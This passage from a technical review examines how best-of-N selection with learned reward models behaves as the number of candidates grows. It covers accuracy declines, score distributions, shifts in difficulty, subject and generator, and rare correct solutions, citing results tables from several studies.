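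| N | Winner from the low band | Winner from the middle band | Winner from the top band | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 19% | 1% | 12% |
| 10 | 11% | 80% | 10% | 33% |
| 100 | 0% | 37% | 63% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10% |

Increasing N doesn't change the reward model, only which score band the winner comes from, and the final accuracy is the precision of the highest band. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) uses this kind of formula to prove that accuracy can fall as N grows only if precision falls somewhere as the score rises. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) show in *Whether or Where?* that accuracy can have no more turning points than precision does.

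These results explain why the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), a common measure of reward models, is a poor guide to accuracy when N is large. AUROC is the probability q that a random correct candidate outscores a random wrong one. It determines whether a second candidate helps, but it averages over all scores, so errors in the top 1% hardly change it. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from that top 1% almost half the time.

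A different way of using the same scores avoids the decline. Suppose the selector accepts every candidate above a fixed threshold and returns one of the accepted candidates at random. If a accounts for the share of candidates that are correct and accepted, and s for the share accepted in total, Iyengar shows that accuracy is

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

This never falls as N grows. It levels off at a/s, the average precision of all accepted candidates. In the example with three bands, accepting the middle and top bands gives a limit of 38.5%, compared with 10% for always taking the highest score. The method still needs a good threshold, and choosing at random loses the benefit of very high scores when they are reliable.

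Gui and colleagues add that which candidate wins depends only on the order of the scores. Taking the logarithm of positive scores leaves the winner unchanged but changes the means and spreads, and therefore n*. The turning-point formula therefore makes sense only on a scale where the scores of both groups are close to normal.

### How slowly accuracy improves when selection works

Selection with an imperfect reward model can still approach 100% accuracy, but it usually needs many more candidates than selection with an oracle. With an oracle, the failure rate on one problem falls exponentially with N, as the coverage formula implies. At p = 0.1, the failure rate halves with about every seven additional candidates.

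For a reward model with normally distributed scores, let r be the spread of the correct scores divided by the spread of the wrong scores. When r is above 1, Yano and colleagues find that the failure rate eventually shrinks roughly in proportion to

N^(−(r² − 1)),

apart from factors that change more slowly. This is polynomial convergence. If r = 1.2, the exponent is −0.44, and halving the failure rate takes almost five times as many candidates. After 100 candidates, the next halving needs nearly 400 more, and the one after that needs almost 2,000 more.

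If the two spreads are equal and only the averages differ, the improvement is even slower. If the averages are one standard deviation apart, the approximation implies that going from 100 to 10,000 candidates reduces the failure rate by a factor of only about 3.5. With equal spreads, lowering the solve rate from 0.1 to 0.01 also multiplies the failure rate by about 11 at any given large N.

A nearly flat accuracy curve could therefore mean that selection has reached its limit or that it is still improving too slowly to notice. Repeated-sampling experiments have found such plateaus even while coverage kept rising. The distinction often matters little for choosing N, because in both cases another thousand candidates would improve accuracy very little.

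### What measured scores look like

Yano and colleagues tested their theory on 2,878 problem-generator pairs, each with 10,000 responses that Brown and colleagues had released. The problems covered school and competition mathematics, formal proofs and programming. Six reward models scored the responses.

The score averages and variances reported for three combinations of problem set and generator largely fit the rise-and-fall pattern. Correct solutions had the higher average score in all 18 comparisons, and wrong solutions had the larger variance in 16. On MATH problems with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the generator, the reward model RAMO gave correct solutions an average score of −2.1 and wrong ones −3.2, with variances of 2.0 and 4.3. With these numbers, the formula gives n* of about 4. For a 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, it gives about 70. These averages cover many problems, so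 neither number is the turning point for any single problem, but accuracy did fall particularly often with RAMO.

Individual problems vary more. In 71% of them, correct solutions had the higher average score and wrong ones the wider spread, which predicts that accuracy will rise and then fall as N grows. Correct solutions had both the higher average and the wider spread in about 18% of problems, and neither in about 10%. In the remaining 1% or so, correct solutions had a lower average but a wider spread, which predicts that accuracy will fall and then recover.

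Under this classification, best-of-N should get worse on 71% of problems as N grows without limit, but the fall may begin only at an N far too large to use in practice. The classification also assumes that scores are normally distributed, which is often a poor fit. In a detailed check on MATH solutions from Pythia-12B, a statistical test accepted a normal distribution for 45% of the sets of scores that the 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model gave to correct solutions, and for 23% of the sets it gave to wrong ones.

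With an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, accuracy over all the problems rose from 33.5% at N = 32 to 39.5% at N = 8,192. Among the cases that Yano and colleagues classed as reward hacking, it rose slightly from 15.7% at N = 32 to 16.2% at N = 256, then fell to 4.9% at N = 8,192. Gains on other problems outweighed these losses. The N that maximises average accuracy can therefore be far too large for a substantial group of problems.

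Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, using public pools of 32 responses per question, and found few declines in average accuracy within each task. In 6 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of responses were correct less often than the pool as a whole. All 6 were on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems. With one of these reward models, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and fell 5.9 percentage points by N = 32. With three others, accuracy was best at N = 1. The largest of the three, Nemotron-340B, lost 7.6 points by N = 32, so accuracy can decline even with a large reward model.

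In a separate experiment, they drew 256 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH-500 and grade-school mathematics. When the reward models received both the question and the answer, none of the four produced a statistically clear decline in accuracy as N grew. These results suggest that average accuracy falls less often than Yano's classification might imply, at least on familiar mathematics and at moderate N.

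The two sets of results are compatible because they cover very different ranges of N. A fault confined to the top 0.1% of scores can change accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points at N = 32, so it would be hard to detect in a trial of that size, even though it could affect most selections from 1,000 candidates.

Gui and colleagues also simulated reward models whose score equals the true quality plus an independent random error. With normal errors of constant spread, accuracy kept rising as N grew. With somewhat heavier tails, which make extreme errors more common, accuracy rose and then fell back towards that of a random choice. When the errors were normal but larger for poor solutions, selection could become worse than random. This agrees with Yano's account, in which wrong solutions vary more.

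A pool of candidates with known answers is a more reliable guide to choosing N than the formula for n*. If a labelled problem has K scored candidates, accuracy can be estimated for any N up to K by repeatedly drawing N of them at random and recording how often the highest-scoring one is correct. Averaging these estimates over problems gives a curve, and the smallest N close to its peak is usually the sensible choice. Gui and colleagues warn against extending a rising curve beyond the size of the pool. In one of their simulations, the errors had tails only slightly heavier than those of a normal distribution, and quality was still rising at N = 512 even though in theory it must eventually fall.

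## When the problems or solutions are unlike the training data

A labelled pool is a good guide for choosing N only if later problems and solutions resemble those in the pool. The reward model has the same limit because it was trained on particular problems and on solutions from particular generators. How much selection suffers depends on whether the change is in the problems' difficulty, their subject, the generator, or only a few unusual candidates in an otherwise familiar pool.

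### Harder problems

MATH sorts its problems into five levels of difficulty, so researchers can leave a level out of training and then test on it. Yu, Li and Wang (2025) did this with Level 4 and with Level 5 in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*. They studied beam search, which is related to best-of-N but selects among unfinished solutions. The generator writes many candidates for the first step, a reward model scores them, and the search keeps the few with the highest scores. The generator then continues each of those in several ways, and the scoring and selection repeat until the remaining solutions are complete.

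The search kept 32 of 256 partial solutions at every step and finished with 32 solutions. Yu, Li and Wang compared the coverage of these solutions with that of 32 solutions sampled independently, without a reward model. They used two kinds of scorer, each with 7 billion parameters. One was a value model, which learns from final-answer labels to estimate how likely a partial solution is to end in the right answer. The other was a process reward model trained on rollout labels. The table gives the coverage of search minus that of independent sampling, in percentage points.

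| Test problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process model, 1 solution | Process model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, left out of training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
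| Level 5, left out of training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Search does better at every level with one solution but worse at every level with 32, even though it generates eight candidates for every step it keeps.

Most of the loss on hard problems appears even when the training data include them. For the value model, the gap grows by about 21 points between Level 1 and Level 5, and leaving Level 5 out of training adds another 9. Level 5 makes up roughly a quarter of the 500 test problems, so those 9 points correspond to about a dozen problems. For the process model, leaving out a level adds only one or two points, or two to three problems.

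Even the 9 points don't measure the scorer's loss alone, because the generator was also trained without Level 5. With the process model, search can trail independent sampling by at most the latter's coverage. If leaving out Level 5 lowered that coverage, the gap had less room to grow, which may partly explain why it barely changed.

Yu, Li and Wang also sorted the value model's failed searches by cause, this time with searches that kept 8 of 64 partial solutions at each step. They called a partial solution valid if at least one of several completions (16 on MATH) reached the right answer. Selection caused 77% to 89% of the failures, meaning that the search had valid partial solutions at some step and discarded them all. With the DeepSeekMath generator, the share was 80% on all of MATH, 84% on the omitted Level 4 and 81% on the omitted Level 5. It was highest, at 89%, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school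 problems. Unfamiliar difficulty therefore hardly changed the share of failures caused by selection.

The true share of selection failures on the hardest problems may be somewhat higher, because all 16 completions can fail even from a valid partial solution, and the analysis can then misclassify a selection failure as a generation failure.

Another experiment suggests more clearly that the scores became less useful on the omitted levels. The search drew partial solutions at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(score/T), instead of keeping the top scorers. At T = 10, a candidate with a score of 1 is only about 11% more likely to be drawn than one with a score of 0, so the choice is close to random. This near-random choice kept a valid partial solution more often than keeping the top scorers did, by 1.6 points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on each omitted level. Part of the benefit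 may come from variety, since the eight top scorers can be near-copies that share one mistake. Best-of-N returns a single candidate and would not get that benefit, so the result does not support choosing its answer at random.

A scorer's mistakes also compound during search, but not in best-of-N. If search keeps a valid partial solution 97% of the time at each of ten steps, it has one at the end only 74% of the time. Best-of-N keeps every correct candidate until it makes a single choice among finished solutions. The figures for beam search are therefore evidence about how scorers behave on hard problems, but they don't predict how much best-of-N's performance will drop.

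### Why some scorers still help on harder problems

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) got more encouraging results from a larger jump in difficulty. They trained both the generator and the scorer on Levels 1 to 3 of MATH and tested them on Levels 4 and 5. The scorer learned from human step labels and from final-answer labels. The table shows accuracy on the harder levels with 1,024 candidates. Weighted voting adds up the scores of all candidates that reach the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

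| Generator | Scorer | Majority vote | Best-of-N | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 7 billion | 19.2% | 19.9% | 24.1% |
| 7 billion | 34 billion | 19.2% | 26.0% | 27.8% |
| 34 billion | 7 billion | 26.4% | 24.4% | 30.7% |
| 34 billion | 34 billion | 26.4% | 27.0% | 32.6% |

The smaller generator solved about 7% of these problems with a single sample, and the larger one solved 10%. Best-of-N more than doubled these rates in every pairing of generator and scorer, although the scorers' labels came only from easier problems. But it clearly beat majority vote only when the large scorer scored the small generator's solutions, and it was 2 points worse than majority vote when the small scorer scored the large generator's. Weighted voting did best in all four pairings.

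On Levels 1 to 3, which the scorers had trained on, best-of-N trailed majority vote in the same three pairings where it gained little or lost on the harder levels. Unfamiliar difficulty therefore doesn't explain why best-of-N did poorly. These comparisons also don't show how much the scorers lost by not being trained on hard problems. Measuring that would require comparing them with scorers trained on all five levels.

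Lightman and colleagues tested their scorer on problems that differed from its training data in source as well as difficulty. They trained it with step labels for MATH problems only, then tested it on more than 200 questions from recent American AP exams and AMC mathematics competitions. The AP exams covered college-level calculus, physics and chemistry. All the exams appeared after the researchers had compiled the generator's pre-training data, so the generator is unlikely to have memorised the questions.

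With 100 candidates per question, the process reward model reached 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority vote 61.3%. The process model came first on every exam. The outcome model fell below majority vote on all three AP exams, including calculus, where it scored 68.9% against 80.0%. Its small overall lead over majority vote came entirely from the AMC questions, where it scored 49.1% against 32.8%. Each AP exam had 60 questions or fewer, so the differences on any one exam are imprecise. But they are enough to show that a reward model can beat majority vote on average over unfamiliar problems and still do worse in some subjects.

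These results conflict less with those of Yu, Li and Wang than they seem to, because the comparisons differ. Yu, Li and Wang measure against coverage, the accuracy a perfect selector would reach, while Sun and Lightman measure against majority vote or a single draw. A scorer can beat both majority vote and a single draw and still miss most of the correct candidates. Sun and colleagues report both comparisons for APPS, a set of programming problems. They trained a generator and an outcome reward model with 34 billion parameters on the introductory problems only.

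| Problems | One program | Best of 16 | Coverage at 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory (used in training) | 21.0% | 30.0% | 44.0% |
| Interview | 3.3% | 10.7% | 18.3% |
| Competition | 0% | 3.0% | 8.0% |

Selection clearly helps on the interview problems, where it triples accuracy compared with generating a single program. It also gets worse relative to coverage as problems get harder. Best-of-16 reaches about 68% of the available coverage on introductory problems, 58% on interview problems and 38% on competition problems. The competition figure is weak evidence, since the pools contained a correct program for only 8 of the 100 problems.

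The source of the step labels is a less likely explanation for the difference. Yu, Li and Wang trained their process model on labels from rollouts, while the mathematics results above used human labels. But Sun and colleagues found that scorers trained on rollout labels also helped on the harder levels. So someone moving to harder problems can expect a familiar kind of scorer to remain somewhat useful, especially in a weighted vote, though a growing share of the correct candidates will go unused.

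### New subjects

Most advice about reward models comes from work on mathematics, and some of it doesn't hold in other subjects. Lee and colleagues compared four kinds of reward model on MMLU-Pro, which has ten-option multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, including law, history, health and engineering. They trained the models on 5,750 questions, with about 15 solutions to each from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested them on 2,063 others. A larger Llama model labeled the steps.

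In mathematics, the results agreed with earlier research: the discriminative process model beat the discriminative outcome model, and the generative models beat both. Across the 14 areas, the discriminative process model no longer beat the discriminative outcome model, and the generative process model was no longer competitive. Only the generative outcome model consistently improved selection in every area.

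The training data covered all 14 areas, so this comparison does not test an unseen subject. Lee and colleagues also trained separate models on each area alone. The discriminative models did much worse than when trained on all 14, even though they were tested on the area they had trained on, while the generative models lost little and sometimes improved. No area had more than 500 training questions, and history had only 81. Training on the other subjects had evidently helped the discriminative models.

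Scoring steps becomes less reliable as solutions get longer. If a process model wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, a correct 5-step solution has about a 90% chance of having no step rejected, but a correct 20-step solution has only a 67% chance. Using the lowest step score as the solution's score, as Lee and colleagues did, doesn't avoid this, because one wrongly low score is enough to get the solution rejected. A long solution also has more steps in which an earlier mistake can be corrected, and process models often fail to detect the correction.

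Lee and colleagues give a more formal version of this argument for step scores that are multiplied together. Let T be the number of steps, σ² the least variance that each step adds to the error in the logarithm of the score, and γ a limit on how far errors at different steps cancel. The expected squared error is then at least

(σ² − 2γ) × T,

so it grows in proportion to the length. Their corresponding bound for outcome models doesn't depend on T, but only because they assume that the variance of an outcome model's error doesn't grow with length. The theorem explains how errors accumulate over steps. It can't establish that outcome models are safe on long solutions, which is a matter for experiment.

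In the experiments, the two process models lost accuracy faster than the outcome models as solutions got longer. Across the 14 subjects, the generative process model's gain over majority vote had a correlation of −0.61 with the average number of steps. The correlation was only −0.06 for the discriminative process model, and it was positive for the outcome models, at 0.32 and 0.40. Only the generative process model's correlation is significant at the 5% level, which with 14 subjects requires a magnitude above about 0.53.

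That model struggled partly because its developers' filter on written checks had removed many of the long solutions from its training data. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to shift to match another, was 0.2 between the lengths of the training and test solutions before filtering. After filtering, it was 0.5 for the generative outcome model's data and 3.1 for the generative process model's. Subjects with a larger distance also had smaller gains. The filter had made ordinary test solutions out-of-distribution in length, even though both the subjects and the generator were familiar. Comparing the lengths of solutions before and after filtering is an easy way to catch this.

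Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, come closer to testing a subject that the step labels did not cover. They trained reward models on chat, mathematics and programming, but the process model had labels on intermediate steps only for mathematics. With 64 candidates, it beat an outcome model on MATH-500 at every model size they tried. Neither was consistently better on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, or LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. With 9 billion parameters, the process model did better than the outcome model on programming and worse on science. With 32 billion, it did better on science and worse on programming.

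The pattern suggests that step labels help mainly in subjects close to the one they came from. But step scoring can work in other subjects, since Lightman's process model did well in chemistry and physics. Those exams involve a lot of calculation, so their solutions may resemble MATH solutions more than a legal argument would. Reward models can fail much more severely on tasks further from their training data. The one that Yu, Wu and Block tested collapsed on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks.

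### New generators

A team that upgrades its generator will often keep the old reward model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, tested what happens when a scorer trained on one generator's solutions has to choose among a stronger generator's. They labelled each step from 16 completions, and compared soft and hard labels with a label of their own that lies between the two. If c is the share of completions that succeed, their label is

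(1/η) × log(1 − c + c × e^η).

The parameter η controls how much a few successes count. With c = 0.25 and η = 2, the label is 0.48, compared with a soft label of 0.25 and a hard label of 1.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues first trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on solutions from Mistral-MetaMath-7B, which solves 29.4% of MATH-500 in one try. They then used these reward models to choose among solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL. As the number of candidates grew, accuracy rose more slowly than it had on the Mistral model's own solutions, and with the outcome reward model it fell. The researchers suggest that the reward model had learned the weaker model's limits, and so gave low scores to correct steps from which only the stronger model could solve the problem.

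In a second test, the reward models learned from DeepSeek-math-7B-instruct and chose among solutions from OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B, which solves 66.2% of MATH-500 in one try.

| Number of candidates | Entropy-regularised labels | Soft labels | Hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69.1% | 67.5% | 69.2% |
| 8 | 70.4% | 69.1% | 69.2% |
| 16 | 70.5% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| 32 | 70.3% | 68.8% | 69.6% |
| 64 | 70.4% | 68.3% | 68.8% |

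All three scorers still did better than a single draw, so a reward model trained on a weaker generator can be useful. But almost all the gain came from the first 8 candidates, and with soft or hard labels accuracy fell by about a point between 16 and 64 candidates. Part of that decline may be noise, since the standard deviations between runs were 0.4 to 0.8 points.

The change of generator can't fully explain the flat curves. When the same kind of reward model chose among solutions from DeepSeek-math-7B-instruct, the generator it had trained on, the gain on MATH-500 from 4 to 64 candidates was also small, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues again saw reward hacking at large N. The size of the reward model matters too. On the Mistral generator's familiar solutions, a 1-billion-parameter version peaked at 37.0% with 16 candidates and fell to 36.3% with 64, while a 3-billion version kept improving,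 from 35.6% with 4 candidates to 41.9% with 64. Isolating the effect of the generator would require training a second reward model on OpenMath2's solutions and having both reward models choose from the same pools.

Other tests of reward models on solutions from a new generator gave mixed results. The process models that Liu and colleagues tried transferred poorly. Lee and colleagues tested their reward models on solutions from four other generators, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and the generative outcome model still did best overall. Hou and colleagues trained on solutions from GLM models and tested on solutions from Llama3-8B-Instruct, where their process model generally still beat the outcome model in mathematics. The 9-billion-parameter version of the process model did badly on GPQA with both generators, so the subject seems to have mattered more there than which generator produced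 the solutions.

An old reward model is therefore worth trying with a new generator, but N needs to be chosen again. On the figures above, generating and scoring 64 candidates instead of 8 would have taken eight times as much compute and gained nothing.

### Unusual candidates in a familiar pool

A large pool contains some odd solutions even when the problems and the generator are familiar. In *Rewarding Curse*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) examined which wrong solutions get the highest scores. They used MATH-500, with Qwen2.5-3B as the main generator and two Skywork reward models, one scoring whole solutions and one scoring steps. Accuracy levelled off after about 50 candidates, while coverage kept rising. As the pool grew, a new wrong solution sometimes outscored the correct one that had ranked first. This happened more often than majority vote switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

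For each of the 500 problems, Li and colleagues took the highest-scoring wrong solution and counted how many candidates had reached the same final answer. The count was below five on the vast majority of problems. Common wrong answers seldom scored highest among the wrong ones, which the researchers call the inverse long-tail phenomenon.

One explanation is that reward models train on a limited number of solutions per problem, typically a pair with one right and one wrong. The model learns to reject the common mistakes that appear in this data, but it has to extrapolate to rare mistakes that don't, and it sometimes gives them high scores. If this is right, a rare answer among the candidates is a sign that the solution is far from the training data.

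The temperature experiments fit this account. Sampling temperature controls how random the generator's choices are. As Li and colleagues raised it, best-of-N accuracy fell steadily, while majority vote and coverage stayed fairly stable up to a temperature of about 0.9. Over the same range, the wrong answers became more varied, as measured by entropy, which is low when most wrong candidates share one answer and high when they scatter over many. When wrong answers are more scattered, more of them are rare, and the scorer seems weakest on rare wrong answers.

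But the number of top-scoring wrong answers that are rare is hard to interpret without knowing how common rare answers are among all the wrong ones. Suppose a pool has 60 wrong candidates. Twenty share one answer, and the other 40 have answers that each occur fewer than five times. A scorer that scored at random would give a rare answer the top score among the wrong candidates two thirds of the time. Easy problems make this worse. On 163 of the 500 problems, Qwen2.5-3B was right in at least nine of ten trial samples, so there were few wrong candidates and little chance for any wrong answer to become common.

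Variety alone could also give rare answers the highest scores. Twenty solutions that make the same mistake in nearly the same words will get similar scores, so the highest will be only slightly above the rest. The scores of twenty solutions with different mistakes are closer to independent. If scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of twenty independent scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above a single score. Rare answers would then win more often even if the reward model judged each of them as accurately as the common one.

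Rarity also differs from distance from the training data. Li and colleagues counted final answers, and one arithmetic slip in an otherwise ordinary solution can produce a rare final answer. In the problem where Jeff and Brad divide 100 dollars, a solution that sets up 5x = 100 and then writes x = 19 would end in an unusual answer, but almost all its text would resemble the training data of a reward model trained on school mathematics. Conversely, a mistake that one generator makes often may be missing from a reward model's training data if other models wrote those solutions.

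The temperature results have a similar problem. A higher temperature makes the wrong answers more varied, but it can also make the text stranger and lower the solve rate, so part of the fall in best-of-N accuracy could come from having fewer correct candidates. Stable coverage doesn't rule this out, because with 16 candidates, coverage of a single problem stays above 97% even if the solve rate drops from 0.4 to 0.2. Majority vote can also stay stable, as long as the right answer remains the most common one.

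To separate these explanations, one could first check whether rare answers make up a larger share of the top-scoring wrong candidates than of all wrong candidates. If the share is clearly larger, the next step is to measure how far each solution is from the reward model's training data, for example by comparing the model's internal representations of the two. Distance would be the better explanation if, among equally rare answers, scores were less accurate for solutions farther from the training data.

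The practical consequences are the same whichever explanation is right. A high-scoring answer that almost no other candidate reached deserves extra suspicion. On hard problems, though, the correct answer may be just as rare, and Li and colleagues found that best-of-N did better than majority vote on their hardest problems. Temperature should be chosen by the accuracy of the selected answers, because a setting that seems harmless for coverage or voting can be too high for best-of-N.

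## When correct solutions are very rare

On a very hard problem, selection can fail even when the problem and the solutions resemble the reward model's training data. Suppose the solve rate is 0.001 and the generator produces 1,000 candidates. There is a 63% chance that at least one is correct, and when that happens, usually only one or two are. Suppose a random wrong candidate outscores a random correct one 1% of the time, which is an AUROC of 0.99. On average, about ten of the 999 wrong candidates will still outscore a lone correct one.

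With a solve rate of 0.5 and 10 candidates, the same reward model does very well. The pool has about five correct and five wrong candidates. On average, only 0.05 wrong candidates rank above each correct one, and best-of-N succeeds if any correct candidate ranks first.

### How often a lone correct candidate wins

A lone correct candidate can still win even when an average of ten wrong candidates score higher. If correct and wrong scores are normally distributed with equal spreads, it beats all 999 wrong candidates about 52% of the time. In a typical pool, few or no wrong candidates score above it, but in some pools it scores badly and a hundred do, which raises the average. If every correct solution instead gets the same score and 1% of wrong solutions score higher, the correct candidate wins only about once in 23,000 pools.

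The table compares these cases with a checker that only accepts or rejects. The checker accepts every correct solution and 1% of wrong ones, and the selector returns an accepted candidate at random.

| | p = 0.5, N = 10 | p = 0.001, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 99.9% | 63% |
| Accuracy with normal scores and equal spreads | over 99% | 40% |
| Accuracy with the accept-or-reject checker | 98.9% | 9% |
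| Accuracy if all correct solutions get the same score | 95% | under 0.01% |

All three scorers look good on the easier problem. On the harder one, their accuracy ranges from 40% to almost zero, depending on how high the best wrong solutions score.

The accept-or-reject checker works like the threshold selector described earlier, so its accuracy can't exceed the precision of the accepted candidates. If it accepts a share t of correct solutions and a share f of wrong ones, Iyengar's limit becomes

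tp / (tp + f(1 − p)).

When p is small and t is close to 1, accuracy can reach 50% only if f is no larger than about p. At a solve rate of 0.001, this means the checker can accept at most about one in every 1,000 wrong solutions. To reach 90% accuracy, it can accept at most about one in every 9,000.

Rejecting correct solutions also reduces accuracy by a larger proportion when they are rare. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) gives a formula for this case, in which the selector returns a random candidate if the checker rejects them all. If the checker still accepts 1% of wrong solutions but now rejects half of the correct ones, accuracy falls from 98.9% to 94.6% on the easier problem, where other correct candidates remain. On the harder problem, it falls by almost half, from 9.1% to 4.8%. Zhou and colleagues found that checkers do reject correct solutions more often on harder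 problems.

### Finding rare solutions in large pools

In the repeated-sampling experiment described earlier, Brown and colleagues also tested GSM8K problems and a larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The accuracy of majority vote, best-of-N and weighted voting levelled off at around 100 samples, while coverage kept rising past 95%.

Majority vote will level off because a few correct solutions can't change the most common answer. Best-of-N could in principle have selected one of them, but it mostly didn't with the 8-billion-parameter reward model in this experiment.

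Rarity explains only part of the gap. Iyengar reanalysed the released samples and found that the smaller Llama model almost never solved 44 of the 128 MATH problems. Correct solutions were more common on the other 84. The best result that Brown and colleagues quote for selection on MATH is 41.41%, or 53 problems. Even if all 53 were among those 84, selection failed on the remaining 31, where correct solutions were not especially rare.

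Using a second generator may not help much on the problems where correct solutions are rarest. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the solve rates of the smaller Llama model and Gemma-7B, so the two models had low solve rates on mostly the same problems.

A scorer could do little to identify the rare correct answers if they were lucky guesses at the end of nonsensical reasoning. To check whether they were, Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K solutions, three per problem, in which the smaller Llama model had reached the right answer.

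| Solve rate | Solutions read | Valid reasoning | Faulty reasoning | Wrong answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 15 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| 10–25% | 30 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| 25–75% | 30 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| 75–100% | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The reasoning was mostly valid even on problems that the model rarely solved, so a scorer had valid reasoning to detect. But there is little evidence for the hardest problems. Excluding the problem with the wrong answer key, the group with the lowest solve rates has only 12 solutions to four grade-school problems. Solve rates in that group are as high as 10%, a hundred times the rate in the opening example.

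Lucky answers also make up a larger share of the "correct" ones as the solve rate falls. Suppose one solution in 2,000 reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. These solutions are 0.5% of those marked correct when the measured solve rate is 10%, but half when it is 0.1%. Errors in the answer key cause a similar problem, because a model that correctly answers a question with a wrong key will have a very low measured solve rate on it. The only GSM8K problem that the larger Llama model never "solved" in 10,000 attempts was the one with the wrong key.

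### Do reward models help more on hard questions?

Li and colleagues found that reward models do worse than majority vote on easy questions and better on hard ones, which seems to conflict with the findings above. They sorted the MATH-500 problems into five levels by how often Qwen2.5-3B solved them in ten trial samples. The easiest level contains problems it solved nine or ten times, and the hardest contains those it solved once or never. The table gives accuracy with 128 candidates.

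| Level | Problems | Majority vote | Best-of-N, outcome model | Best-of-N, process model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 163 | 98.8% | 99.4% | 88.3% |
| 2 | 83 | 98.8% | 92.8% | 71.1% |
| 3 | 56 | 80.4% | 69.6% | 78.6% |
| 4 | 65 | 49.2% | 58.5% | 53.8% |
| 5 (hardest) | 133 | 5.3% | 17.3% | 21.8% |
| All | 500 | 65.4% | 67.8% | 62.2% |

This pattern comes partly from sorting the problems by solve rate. Majority vote fails when the most common answer is wrong, so the sorting largely separates problems where the vote succeeds from those where it fails. Picking a candidate at random gives an accuracy equal to the solve rate, so even a scorer with no information would lose to the vote on easy problems and could beat it on hard ones.

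*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (Korman, 2026) shows this effect directly because its results include random choice. Korman trained a second model to reconstruct a solution's reasoning from the problem and the final answer, and scored each candidate by the average log-probability this model gives to the candidate's reasoning. The generator, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote 32 solutions to each GSM8K problem, and Korman kept only the problems that had both correct and wrong solutions.

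| Share of candidates that are correct | Problems | Learned scorer | Majority vote | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 141 | 38.3% | 19.3% | 21.7% |
| Majority | 331 | 92.7% | 99.7% | 84.8% |

Random choice does slightly better than the vote where correct candidates are in the minority and much worse where they are in the majority. Beating the vote on the hard problems is therefore weak evidence that a scorer can recognize correct solutions. The learned scorer also beats random choice in both groups, by 17 and 8 points, so its scores do carry information. But it still picks a wrong candidate on 62% of the problems in the minority group, even though every pool contains a correct one (100% coverage).

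The vote can beat random choice even when fewer than half of the candidates are correct, because the correct answer can still be the most common one if the wrong answers are scattered. Korman writes that it cannot, but on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given value, the vote scored 38.8% on problems where correct candidates were a minority, and random choice scored 19.6%. The learned scorer reached 92.9% on the same problems. A program can check a Countdown answer directly, though, so this result is weak evidence about problems that need a reward model.

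Li's results can also be compared with random choice. On the hardest level, a random pick would probably be right less than 10% of the time, so both reward models did better than chance. On the easiest level, a random pick would probably be right more than 90% of the time, but the process model was right only 88.3% of the time. The way the problems were sorted can't explain that shortfall, because the process model was choosing wrong candidates from pools that were almost entirely correct.

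The hardest level also covers a wider range of difficulty than its name suggests, because ten samples can't distinguish a solve rate of 5% from one of 0.1%. Even a problem with a true solve rate of 20% has a 38% chance of being solved at most once in ten tries. The process model succeeded on 29 of the 133 problems in this level, and these may have been mostly the easier ones.

The two findings are compatible because Li and colleagues compare reward models with majority vote, while Brown and colleagues compare them with coverage. On the hardest MATH problems, the better reward model solved about four times as many as majority vote but still missed 78% of them. Results were similar on OlympiadBench, a set of harder competition problems. On the 130 hardest of 200 problems, with 32 candidates per problem, majority vote solved 1, the outcome model 5 and the process model 9.

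The better choice between the two methods also depends on the mix of easy and hard problems. Across MATH-500, the outcome model solved 12 more problems than the vote, because its gains on hard problems outweighed its losses on easier ones. The process model gained more on the hardest level but solved 16 fewer overall.

A selector can occasionally find the only correct candidate in a pool, even when most of the others agree on a wrong answer. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes such a case on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. Twelve candidates gave one wrong answer, eight gave another, and one was correct. A language model that read every candidate's full reasoning chose the correct one.

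This judge solved a net 7 more puzzles than majority vote. The correct answer was not the most common one in any of the 7, but this must be true whenever a selector succeeds where the vote fails. The benchmark also allows two guesses per puzzle, so the judge could submit an unusual answer without giving up the popular one.

### Results from OpenAI and Anthropic

Two laboratories have reported larger gains from learned scorers on their own models, but with few details.

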